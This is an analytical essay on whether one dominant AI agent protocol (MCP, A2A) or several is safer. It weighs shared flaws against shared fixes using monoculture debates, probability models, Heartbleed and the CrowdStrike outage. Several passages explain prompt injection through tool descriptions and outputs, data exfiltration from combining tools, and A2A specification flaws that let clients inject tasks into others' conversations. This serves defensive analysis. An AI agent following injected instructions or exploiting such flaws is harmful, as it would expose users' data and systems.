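# One Dominant Agent Protocol or Several: The Consequences for Safety

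## How agent protocols work and what can be shared

An agent protocol is an agreed message format and set of rules that artificial intelligence (AI) agents use to reach tools, data or other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, has become the usual way to connect agents to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate tasks to another. When many agents use the same protocol, developers can add consent, logging and access checks for all of them in one place. However, one design flaw or compromised directory of tools could also affect all of those agents at once.

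A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act. The software shows the model a list of available actions, carries out the one the model selects, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats until the task ends. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Olvera (2025) described using Anthropic's assistant Claude as an agent, which built a spreadsheet of recent Nobel laureates from hundreds of emails and then got the start time of a dinner wrong twice.

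Most online services have an application programming interface (API), a defined way for other programs to request data or actions, but every API is different. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), developers at first wrote separate code for each connection. Plugin systems such as OpenAI's then standardized how tools were described but tied developers to one company's models, whereas MCP works with any model.

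### One tool call through MCP

In an example from the official Model Context Protocol (2026) guide, a user asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco. Three pieces of software take part. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server, here a weather service, is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's computer or somewhere on the internet. The client is a connector inside the host, and the host creates one for each server.

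The client requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name (`weather_current`), a schema of the inputs it accepts (a location and, optionally, the units) and a description, in ordinary language, of what the tool does and when to use it. The host combines the lists from all connected servers and passes them to the model. The model reads the descriptions along with the user's question and, if a tool looks useful, produces a structured request, such as one for `weather_current` with San Francisco as the location and imperial units. The model isn't directly connected to the server, so the host intercepts the request, can ask the user to approve it, and hands it to the right client, which sends it on. The server looks up the weather and returns text, the host adds this text to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

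In MCP, a tool's description goes into the model's input, so it can directly affect what the model does, whereas a misleading manual for an ordinary API may confuse a programmer but cannot make a program do anything. Any text the tool returns also goes into the input. Language models do not reliably separate information from instructions in what they read, which makes prompt injection possible: an attacker plants text in a web page, an email, a tool's output or a tool's description, and the model follows it as though the user had written it. In the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) addresses part of this problem by requiring clients to treat a server's own labels for how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server.

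MCP's design also limits what each server can learn. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, which enforces consent and security policy, and servers cannot see into one another. But the model reads material from all the servers together, so a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March places the risk in the session as a whole. A user may combine a tool that reads private files, another that fetches untrusted pages and another that can send data out. The danger comes from combining these tools, and no single server's operator can see the combination.

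A calendar server must identify the user before it opens a calendar, whereas a weather server can answer anyone. For remote servers, the MCP guide recommends OAuth, a web standard older than AI agents. The user signs in with an authorization server and approves certain kinds of access. The authorization server then issues a token, a string of characters that the client attaches to its requests in place of a password. A token can expire, and it can limit access, for example by letting the client read the calendar but not change it. Anthropic originally designed MCP to connect its desktop application to local files and simple tools, and authentication came later, as Olvera reported. The authorization rules have kept changing since.

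### One task delegated through A2A

A tool call usually involves one request and one result. Google designed A2A for longer exchanges, in which one company's agent hands work to another's. This work can take hours and involve questions in both directions. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant whose manager agent urgently needs an ingredient. The agent reads the restaurant's inventory system through MCP and deals with suppliers' agents through A2A.

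The manager agent first needs the supplier's agent card, a file that usually sits at a fixed web address. The card lists the supplier's agent's skills, the addresses and protocol versions at which it accepts requests, and the credentials it requires. The manager agent authenticates and sends a message with the order. The supplier's agent may answer a simple question directly. For longer work, it opens a task with its own identifier, and the manager agent can follow the task's state by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open or registering an address for updates. If the ingredient is out of stock, the supplier's agent can pause the task, mark it as needing input, suggest a substitute, and resume after the reply. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and the supplier's agent returns any output, perhaps a quotation, as what A2A calls an artifact.

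The manager agent never learns how the supplier's agent did the work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the remote agent as opaque, meaning the client has no access to its tools, memory, model or internal plan. This lets rival companies cooperate without exposing their systems. However, *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the client cannot verify what the remote agent does with the data and credentials it receives. The paper contrasts this with MCP, where the host keeps control over the servers it connects to. A company can sign its agent card cryptographically, which proves that nobody has altered the card since, but not that the company can be trusted.

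### The arithmetic of integration

A shared protocol saves development work. If *N* agents each need to use *M* tools, and every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write *N* × *M* connectors. With a shared protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one implementation, so the total is *N* + *M*. Ten agents and 50 tools would need 500 connectors without a shared protocol, or 60 implementations with one. The difference grows as agents and tools are added, since an eleventh agent would require 50 more connectors but only one more implementation.

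This arithmetic strongly supports shared protocols, but gives much weaker support for having only one. If there were two rival protocols and every agent and tool supported both, the total would be 120 implementations, still less than a quarter of the 500 private connectors. Even eight protocols would require only 480. A second protocol does double the work, which explains why developers prefer to converge. The count also leaves out quality, and 60 careless implementations are not obviously safer than 500 careful connectors. A developer with one agent and five tools saves nothing by using a shared protocol, since it takes six implementations to replace five connectors.

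### Five things that agents can have in common

Agents that "use the same protocol" may share as many as five things, and a fault in each of them spreads differently.

The most basic thing that products using the same protocol share is its written specification. A weakness in the specification's rules, called a specification flaw, is present in all software that follows them. Products may also share a software development kit (SDK), a ready-made library that saves developers from implementing the rules by hand. MCP has four main SDKs, for the programming languages TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, and A2A has six. A coding mistake in an SDK is an implementation flaw, and it passes into the products built on that SDK. The SDK's maintainers can fix it without changing the protocol, but each product remains exposed until its developers install the update.

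Users also share the products themselves: hosts such as ChatGPT, popular servers, and gateways. A gateway is a checkpoint that applies one policy and keeps one log for all traffic between agents and servers. A mistake in one host affects only that host's users, but the largest hosts have a great many users.

Registries are directories that people or agents use to find and install servers or to find other agents. MCP has an official registry, and Anthropic keeps a separate directory of connectors for Claude. A2A has no standard registry (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, part 2, 2026). Organizations choose their own catalogs or go straight to an agent's card. A malicious entry in a popular registry can reach users of products that share no code.

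The last part that can be shared is the body that governs changes to the protocol. It carries no agent traffic, so its errors do no immediate damage, but it decides what the next version will require and how long old features remain supported.

Two systems or protocols can share one of these layers without sharing the others. Two companies could write their own MCP software from the specification and install servers only from private registries. They would share every specification flaw but no implementation flaws. MCP and A2A now have a common institutional home but separate specifications and SDKs. Systems that use the same protocol may also run incompatible versions. A2A version 1.0 changed the message format, so an agent that offers only 1.0 rejects a client that supports only version 0.3, and the JavaScript SDK reached 1.0 four months after the specification did. Judging whether "one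 protocol" helps or harms safety therefore requires knowing which layer is shared.

Fragmentation means that several incompatible protocols are in use for the same job, or that one protocol has incompatible versions or interpretations. MCP and A2A are not an example of this, because they do different jobs, and the restaurant's agent uses both in a single order. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. The boundary is a little blurred, since a remote agent with a simple, well-defined skill can also offer it as an MCP tool. The gap between A2A 0.3 and 1.0 is closer to fragmentation than the one between A2A and MCP.

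### How far convergence has gone

Developers have largely converged on one protocol for tool access, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Visual Studio Code had all adopted MCP, and there were more than 10,000 active public servers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare supported it on their cloud platforms. The four main SDKs were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 28 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so this figure can't be used to estimate the number of users, let alone MCP's share of all agent activity. The list of adopters is better evidence of dominance, because it includes Anthropic's main competitors.

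On December 9, 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists eight founding platinum members, at $350,000 each: the three founders, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. The project's maintainers kept day-to-day control of MCP after the donation.

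Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August. On August 17, 2026, A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation too, which by then had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. The Agentic AI Foundation reports in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that over 150 organizations back A2A and that it is in production use, for instance between Huawei's phone assistant and the agents inside apps. The figure does not show how many of the 150 run A2A, which is a stronger commitment than backing it.

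There is less agreement on protocols for other jobs. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys several alternatives for communication between agents, including the Agent Network Protocol, which gives agents decentralized identities for use across the open web, and Coral Protocol, which also covers payments. Competition is greatest over how an agent proves who built it, who operates it and what it may do. Microsoft's proposed AgentMesh and InterSAGE itself would each add a trust layer on top of MCP and A2A. Some newer protocols do different jobs and don't compete with these. AG-UI carries an agent's output to a user's screen, and the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents.

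### Two opposed claims about safety

The claim that convergence makes agents safer starts from the 500 private connectors. Each would need its own sign-in, permission prompt and log, and a security team would have to inspect them one by one. With a shared protocol, the people who maintain the specification can correct a weakness once and distribute the fix through a few SDKs. For example, the July 2026 release of MCP closes a known hole by requiring clients to check which authorization server has answered them, and all four main SDKs supported the new version on the day of release. The release also puts the name of the requested tool in a message header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without knowing anything else about the product that sent it. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Microsoft's Tina Schuchman said the company uses a single MCP endpoint to bring tools together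 while centralizing governance, identity and monitoring. On this view, someone has to build the same controls again for every additional protocol, and may forget to.

The opposing argument is that a shared protocol spreads mistakes as well as corrections. Lotfi and colleagues found 11 vulnerabilities in the A2A specification even when they assumed that everyone, including the attacker, follows all its rules and turns on all its optional protections. One lets an authenticated client insert tasks into another client's conversation, because the rules don't tie a conversation to its owner. The researchers argue that testing one product at a time cannot reveal such gaps, since all compliant products inherit them. Gaire and colleagues similarly argue that because MCP standardizes how models reach tools, an attack that works against one implementation can work against many others. Private connectors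 may each be less secure, but their flaws differ, so an attacker has to break them separately. On this view, a flaw in a dominant protocol could cause failures everywhere on the same day.

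## The theory of software monoculture applied to protocols

Security researchers had a similar dispute about Microsoft Windows in the early 2000s. They took the word monoculture from farming, where it means growing a single variety of crop, and used it for a population of computers so alike that one flaw affects most of them. They wrote mainly about programs, so their arguments apply only partly to agent protocols.

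### The case against Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered national security. They described two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. The first hits a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, but a country can identify such targets and pay to protect them. The second cascades from one ordinary machine to the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that spread by themselves among Windows machines, cascaded quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities.

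Redundancy gives little protection against a cascade. A backup generator can get a hospital through a random breakdown, but adding ten computers with the same flaw gives an attacker ten more machines to compromise. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted governments to use different kinds of systems, and proposed that no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They had little faith in patches. Microsoft was issuing one about every six days, and the patch that would have stopped Slammer was six months old when the worm struck.

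The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had warned about Microsoft's dominance during US antitrust proceedings. Some of the report's proposals, such as making Microsoft release Office for rival systems, belong to competition policy as much as to security. But the report also calls for Microsoft to publish its interfaces and for the law to require interoperability based on common standards. Its ideal is many different programs that all use the same protocols. The report is therefore a better argument against one dominant host or SDK than against one dominant agent protocol.

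### Whether a protocol can be a monoculture

At a conference debate the next year, Geer went further and argued that a protocol could not be a monoculture at all (*Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, 2004). If it could, he said, then TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, would be one too, and the internet still worked. He knew that protocols could have flaws, and attackers had recently exploited some in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. But he blamed the underlying software, because the notation that defines SNMP's messages was so complicated that almost everyone relied on a single program to process it. For agents, the equivalent would be a bug in an SDK that most products share.

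The computer scientist Mark Stamp took a different view in "Risks of Monoculture," published in *Communications of the ACM*. Diversity cannot stop SYN flooding, an attack that abuses the way TCP opens connections, because every correct implementation opens them that way. But it can limit attacks on coding errors, such as the one that let the Blaster worm infect more than 1.4 million Windows systems in less than a month.

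Agent protocols fit Stamp's view better than Geer's. Lotfi and colleagues found 11 vulnerabilities in the A2A specification. Software that follows the specification correctly still has them, so writing more SDKs would not remove them. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) accepts that standardization usually improves security by making implementations consistent, but warns that MCP lets any AI application use any tool, whichever company made the model. A malicious tool that conforms to the standard could therefore compromise several components at once, even without a flaw to exploit.

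### Objections to diversity

Software diversity costs money. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardize their fleets to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. Businesses seem to have agreed. Three years after the Geer report, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), they still expected diversification to cost more than it returned.

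Diversity also divides defenders' attention. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company that adds a second operating system has to watch for vulnerabilities in both. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report against monoculture, later accepted much of this criticism. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two systems run by less expert administrators. He added that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

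Schneier also thought that computers were less alike than the farming analogy implies. The Storm worm infected only one to ten million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because machines with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and patches. Two agents that use MCP can likewise differ in their permissions and in how often they ask for approval. Geer had already answered a version of this point in 2004, arguing that a monoculture requires only enough common vulnerability to pass a critical threshold, not identical machines.

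A determined attacker may not need to reach most machines anyway. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist and Geer's opponent in the 2004 debate, noted that Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still measurably slowed the network. *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports that Charney concluded the world would need millions of operating systems, rather than two, to prevent such damage. His argument is strong for attacks that flood everyone else with traffic, but weaker for data theft, which mostly harms the owners of the infected machines.

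The software engineer David Parnas, in a column in Communications of the ACM, compared diverse systems to a pair of pumps of different makes. The second pump improves reliability only if one is enough to do the job, neither's failure affects the other, their designs differ fundamentally, and they work well together. Parnas doubted that computer systems meet these conditions. Roads, for example, would not be safer if 30% of drivers were told to use the other side. He also warned that protocols that are almost alike often fail to work together. A2A versions 0.3 and 1.0 are a current example. An agent that uses a different protocol can replace a supplier's failed agent only if the customer's agent also supports that protocol.

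By 2007 Geer himself was describing a trade-off. In *The Evolution of Security*, published in ACM Queue, he granted that identical computers are easier to manage with automation, but said that no single pathogen can kill a population whose members are all different. He cited simulations from George Mason University in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike. If that threshold is right, the 50% cap in the 2003 report was too high.

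### Attacks that uniformity prevents

In 2007 the US Air Force was about to require nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and its chief information officer's staff asked for a workshop on the risks. Schneider and Ken Birman, computer scientists at Cornell University, reported the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008). They sorted attacks by who had introduced the weakness.

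A configuration attack exploits a mistake by the person who set up the software, such as leaving an MCP server open to the internet without a sign-in. Uniformity helps against these attacks because experts can prepare one locked-down configuration for everyone, whereas in a varied network somebody will probably misconfigure at least one machine. By the same reasoning, a company with one agent protocol can prepare a single gateway policy and test it well.

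A technology attack exploits a programming or design error by the software's builder. Uniformity makes such errors more harmful because the same attack works on every machine. Specification flaws and bugs in a common SDK are both errors of this kind.

A trust attack exploits the system architect's assumption that certain machines can safely trust one another. Diversity helps the attacker in this case. If ten machines accept one another's requests and each has different vulnerabilities, an attacker can choose the weakest and use it to reach the other nine. Agents that delegate work to one another have the same problem, even if some use A2A and others use a rival protocol, as long as something connects them.

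The workshop participants believed configuration attacks were the most common, so they advised the Air Force to go ahead with its uniform desktops. They had no data on how common each kind of attack was, but said the National Security Agency probably did. They also expected attackers to turn to technology and trust attacks once the easy configuration mistakes were gone, so the advantage of uniformity might shrink over time.

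Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Windows Vista, for example, loaded parts of the operating system at random places in memory, so an attack that relied on their location would usually crash the program, causing an outage instead of a break-in. This defense fails when an interface's rules are themselves mistaken, because every copy of the program follows those rules wherever it sits in memory. The workshop report called standards "a form of monoculture" for this reason, and its greatest concern was standards that let programs download code. Tool descriptions in MCP are text, but a model may act on them, so the same caution seems appropriate.

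### An economic model of correlated failure

Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, modelled a firm that can install one software product on all its computers or divide them between two. Attacks on the first product arrive at rate *a* and attacks on the second at rate *ma*, where *m* is related to the two products' market shares. Some attacks, at rate *ca*, exploit a vulnerability that both products share. These belong to both groups, so the total rate is *a*(1 + *m* − *c*). If the firm has *N* computers, puts a share *x* of them on the first product, and loses each vulnerable computer in an attack with probability *π*, the expected number of failures per attack is

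*E*[*Y*] = *πN* × [(1 − *c*)*x* + (*m* − *c*)(1 − *x*) + *c*] / (1 + *m* − *c*).

As an example, a firm splits 1,000 computers evenly between two products. Attack rates are equal (*m* = 1), attacks always succeed (*π* = 1), and a fifth of the attacks on each product also work on the other (*c* = 0.2). For every ten attacks that a firm with one product faces, the diversified firm faces eight that affect only its first product, eight that affect only its second, and two that affect both. It loses 500 computers in each of the 16 attacks that affect one product and 1,000 in each of the two that affect both, for a total of 10,000. The firm with one product also loses 10,000, because each of its ten attacks affects all 1,000 computers.

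Diversity has made most incidents half as large without reducing the number of failures. Repair staff can deal with only so many computers at a time, so computers that fail together take longer to repair. Diversity therefore reduces the expected loss. An earlier working paper, *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, contrasts this with insurance and investment portfolios, where diversification leaves the expected loss unchanged and so appeals only to people who dislike risk.

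In the model, repairs form a queue. When jobs arrive in batches, the average backlog grows with the average square of the batch size. In the example, the sum of the squared failures falls from 10 million with one product to 6 million with two. It would fall to 5 million if the products shared no vulnerabilities, and would not fall if they shared all of them.

In this model, diversity helps only if the two products attract attacks at comparable rates. If attackers mostly ignore one of them, the firm may do best by using that product everywhere. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk a popular product carries because attackers prefer common targets and infections spread faster among them. A company choosing a protocol for its agents gets the full benefit of compatibility but bears only part of this penalty, since its choice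 also adds to everyone else's risk. Companies may therefore converge on one protocol even when a more even division would be safer for them as a group.

### A worked example with four protocols

Suppose, for illustration, that any agent protocol has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a flaw in one protocol does not make a flaw in another more or less likely. A probability can describe the risk even though attacks are deliberate, because defenders do not know which flaws exist or who will find them. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), write that people who object to assigning probabilities to deliberate attacks misunderstand what is uncertain, and compare the objection with an older mistake about software reliability.

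We can compare three arrangements. In the first, all agents use one protocol. In the second, they form four separate groups of equal size, each with its own protocol. In the third, every agent supports all four protocols, so a flaw in any one of them exposes every agent. In the table, harm grows with the square of the share of agents exposed, so exposing all of them does 16 times as much damage as exposing a quarter.

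| Arrangement | Expected share exposed | Chance that some agents are exposed | Chance that all are exposed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One protocol | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Four separate groups | 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.0001 | 0.0325 |
| Every agent supports all four | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.344 |

With four separate groups, all agents are exposed only if all four protocols have flaws, and the probability of that is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The probability that at least one protocol has a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.344. Incidents are therefore more frequent but smaller than with one protocol, and the expected share of agents exposed is the same.

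For *n* equal groups and a flaw probability *p*, expected harm, measured as the squared share of agents affected, is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.1, two groups give 0.055, four give 0.0325, and no number of groups can bring it below 0.01. Going from one group to two achieves half of the possible improvement, so Schneier's view that two is little better than one looks too pessimistic, at least for groups that are really separate. Unequal groups do much worse. If one protocol has 85% of agents and three others have 5% each, expected harm is about 0.076, so a few niche competitors to MCP would not make much difference.

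Supporting all four protocols produces more than ten times the expected harm of four separate groups. To bring it back to the level of one protocol, developers would have to reduce each protocol's flaw probability from 0.1 to about 0.026. However, supporting four is useful redundancy if the harm is an outage and the agent can switch off the flawed protocol and continue with another. The agent then loses all its connections only if all four fail. Switching protocols does not undo the theft of a file, though, and someone has to notice the flaw before they can switch anything off.

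Separate groups can also turn into the third arrangement without anyone adding a protocol. If agents in different groups trust one another's messages, an attacker who compromises one group may reach the rest. Birman and Schneider call this a trust attack. Where this attack is possible, the 0.344 chance of exposing some agents becomes the chance of exposing all of them.

### How harm and scrutiny change the answer

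The squared measure favors separate groups because it penalizes large incidents. This seems reasonable for outages, since customers can turn to unaffected agents when a quarter fail but not when all do, and repair staff have limited capacity. If harm is proportional to the share of agents exposed, one protocol and four separate groups have the same expected harm. If any breach is a disaster, as when a spy needs only one way into a government, one protocol is better, because the probability of a breach is 0.1 with one protocol and 0.344 with four. Charney's point about Slammer is close to this case. If nothing serious happens until more than 40% of agents are exposed, roughly the threshold in the simulations Geer cited, four protocols are better, because at least two would have to fail, which has a probability of 0.052, compared with 0.1 for the failure of a single shared protocol.

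A dominant protocol might attract more reviewers, who could find and fix flaws before attackers find them. If harm grows with the square of the exposed share, the extra review would have to cut the protocol's flaw probability by about two thirds, from 0.1 to below 0.0325, before one protocol was safer than the four groups. Any reduction would be enough if harm is proportional to the exposed share.

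Dividing the same reviewers among four protocols could also leave each with more flaws. If the flaw probability of all four rose to 0.2 while the single protocol stayed at 0.1, the expected exposed share would double, but the squared measure would still be lower with four protocols, at 0.08 against 0.1. They would lose this advantage once each protocol's flaw probability passed about 0.235. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, 2021) likewise found, in simulations of whole networks, that whether diversity improves security depends on how vulnerable the different versions are.

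### Flaws with a common cause

Different protocols may fail together because the same language models read their messages. Prompt injection can work through any protocol, since most models still cannot distinguish predetermined instructions from users' prompts (*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, 2026). *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes several protocols with quite different designs and notes that prompt injection is a concern across exchanges between agents. Agents built on the same model are especially vulnerable. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one adversarial prompt can make them all fail at once, and that their agreement may then look like evidence that they are right.

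Suppose that half of the 10% risk comes from a common cause. A flaw that affects all four protocols then has probability 0.05, and each protocol also has a separate flaw with probability 0.053, which keeps its total risk at 10%. The chance that all agents in the four groups are exposed rises from 0.0001 to 0.05, a factor of 500. Expected harm on the squared measure rises from 0.0325 to about 0.064. If the whole risk has a common cause, dividing agents among four protocols gives no reduction in expected harm compared with using one.

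Reviewers of a single protocol can't remove the common part either. To match the four groups in this example, they would have to reduce the protocol's own flaw probability from 0.053 to about 0.015, again by roughly 70%. A common cause makes the choice between one protocol and several less important, but it doesn't make it much easier for the single protocol to be the safer option. Better defenses against prompt injection would help with one protocol or several.

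Shared code can have the same effect as shared models. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* (Temizkan, Park and Saydam, 2017) accounts in its model for the fact that different products can contain the same vulnerability. *Vulnerability Webs* (Fritz, Georg and colleagues, 2024) studies a network of 52,897 dependencies between pieces of software, through which bugs such as Heartbleed can reach products that seem unrelated. Two agent protocols whose SDKs use the same encryption component would not be independent.

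It is hard to measure how strongly models fail together, because two models may both miss a question simply because it is difficult. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that in one dataset the apparent similarity of models virtually disappeared after accounting for the difficulty of each item. Agreement alone is therefore not a good basis for inferring a common design fault. For the victims, though, it makes little difference whether an attack defeats every model because the models are alike or because the attack is hard to resist.

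### Reused exploits and fast fixes

The figures so far describe exposure, but an exposed agent suffers no harm until someone attacks it. An exploit usually takes effort to develop, but the attacker can then reuse it against every agent with the same flaw. If attackers have the resources to exploit only one protocol's flaw at a time, they can reach every agent under one protocol but only a quarter under four separate groups. The expected share they hit is then 0.086 with four groups, against 0.1 with one, so diversity now reduces expected harm even when harm is proportional to the number of victims. On the squared measure, expected harm with four groups falls to about 0.021.

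The advantage grows if attackers choose targets by popularity. Suppose they always exploit a flaw in a protocol that everyone uses, but exploit a flaw in a protocol with a quarter of the users only a quarter of the time. The expected share of users they hit falls to 0.025. The advantage disappears if exploits become easy enough to produce that attackers no longer have to choose, or if the same exploit works through every protocol. An instruction hidden in an email may need no changes, because it is addressed to the model.

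Fast fixes favor a single protocol. In a 2004 speech, Geer cited data from the security company Qualys showing that patching has a half-life, a fixed period in which administrators fix half of the systems still vulnerable. If harm at any moment grows with the square of the share still vulnerable, total harm is proportional to the half-life. One protocol then matches four separate groups, with no reduction in the number of flaws, if its users install fixes about three times as fast, for instance with a half-life of ten days instead of a month.

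There are three problems with relying on this. A fix does not help agents that attackers have already compromised, and Geer noted that the Witty worm appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed. A system that delivers a fix to everyone on the same day can also deliver a mistake to everyone, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Finally, a single agent protocol specification allows a fast fix but does not guarantee one, because a correction to the specification has to pass through SDKs and products before it protects anyone.

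### The assumptions that decide the result

The most important and least realistic assumption is that each agent depends on only one protocol and does not trust agents in the other groups. Developers want their products to work with everyone else's, so when a second protocol for the same job becomes popular, they are likely to add it and keep the first. The earlier count of 120 implementations for two rival protocols was based on every agent and tool doing this. In the worked example, if all agents support both protocols, the probability that every agent is exposed is 0.19, almost twice the risk with one protocol. Competition between protocols would then raise the risk of compromise and provide little of the protection that comes from having separate groups.

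If the groups stay separate, the choice depends mainly on which kind of harm matters most. A government worried about every agent failing on the same day should prefer several protocols, unless the dominant one is much less likely to have a flaw or its users install fixes much faster. A company worried about a single leak should prefer one protocol that it can configure and monitor well. Independence mostly affects how much either of them gains from its choice. When the main danger is prompt injection through the same few models, the number of protocols matters less than what an agent can do after following an injected instruction.

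## What earlier software and internet standards show

Older internet software provides figures on how fast people install fixes, how much review popular software gets, and whether groups of users stay separate. What users shared, such as a code library, a security product or a cryptographic key, usually explains the outcome better than the number of protocols does.

### Heartbleed

Browsers and web servers encrypt HTTPS traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). Few developers write their own TLS software, and in 2014 the two most popular web servers, Apache and Nginx, generally relied on a free library called OpenSSL. In March 2012 OpenSSL had released support for Heartbeat, an optional TLS feature that lets one computer check that the other is still connected. The new code used a length stated by the other computer without checking it, so a server could send back up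 to 64 kilobytes of its own memory, sometimes including passwords or the private key that proves the site's identity. OpenSSL disclosed the error, known as Heartbleed, on April 7, 2014.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24–55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. The range is wide because many sites installed the fix before anyone could scan them. The flaw also affected mail servers, printers, security cameras and a point-of-sale system for pizza shops.

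The fault was in the OpenSSL library, not in TLS. Microsoft's web server and other TLS libraries, such as GnuTLS and NSS, were not vulnerable, so sites that used them were unaffected and could still talk to the same browsers as everyone else. Durumeric and colleagues also found 14 flaws in OpenSSL over the previous 13 years that let attackers run code or read private data. Only two came from weaknesses in the protocol. This is only one library's history, but it suggests that for mature protocols, independent implementations can prevent many common-mode failures without a second protocol.

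The specification still contributed to the problem. Heartbeat was meant for a variant of TLS that ordinary websites don't use, but OpenSSL enabled it for everyone. Administrators could not turn it off in a configuration file. Optional features in a shared protocol can add risk even for people who never needed them.

Heartbleed also suggests that a dominant standard does not necessarily attract more reviewers. Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, but the project received negligible financial support, and Durumeric and colleagues thought a code review would probably have found the bug.

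Patching started fast and then slowed sharply. All but five of the top 100 sites had installed the fix within a day. Among the top million, the vulnerable share of HTTPS sites at least halved in two days, to about 11%, but took another eight weeks to fall to 3%. That later decline averaged about a month per halving, and most of it came in the first two weeks. This pattern is a poor fit for a fixed patching half-life like the one Geer described in 2004. The fast start did the most to prevent much of the web from failing at once, but the sites that stayed unpatched matter more when an attacker needs only one careless operator.

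Installing the fix did not protect a site whose private key had already been stolen. Sites also needed new keys and new certificates, the signed files that link a key to a web address. Only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) found that over 87% of vulnerable certificates had not been revoked after three weeks. Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence of attacks before the disclosure, but people began scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours of it.

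Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, the researchers emailed half of the network operators responsible for the remaining vulnerable machines and waited to email the other half. Eight days later, 39.5% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 26.8% of the second. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed, but most had missed those machines or did not control them directly. Even when one fix works for everyone who uses a shared library, someone has to know where the copies are to apply it.

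### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024, by contrast, an update reached its users too quickly. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that large organizations install to detect attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one kind of file could refer to 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because every file until then had accepted any value in the 21st position. On July 19 a new file required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

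CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Withdrawing it did not fix machines that had already crashed. Staff had to repair those by hand, one at a time, and the number of working Windows installations took about ten days to return to normal.

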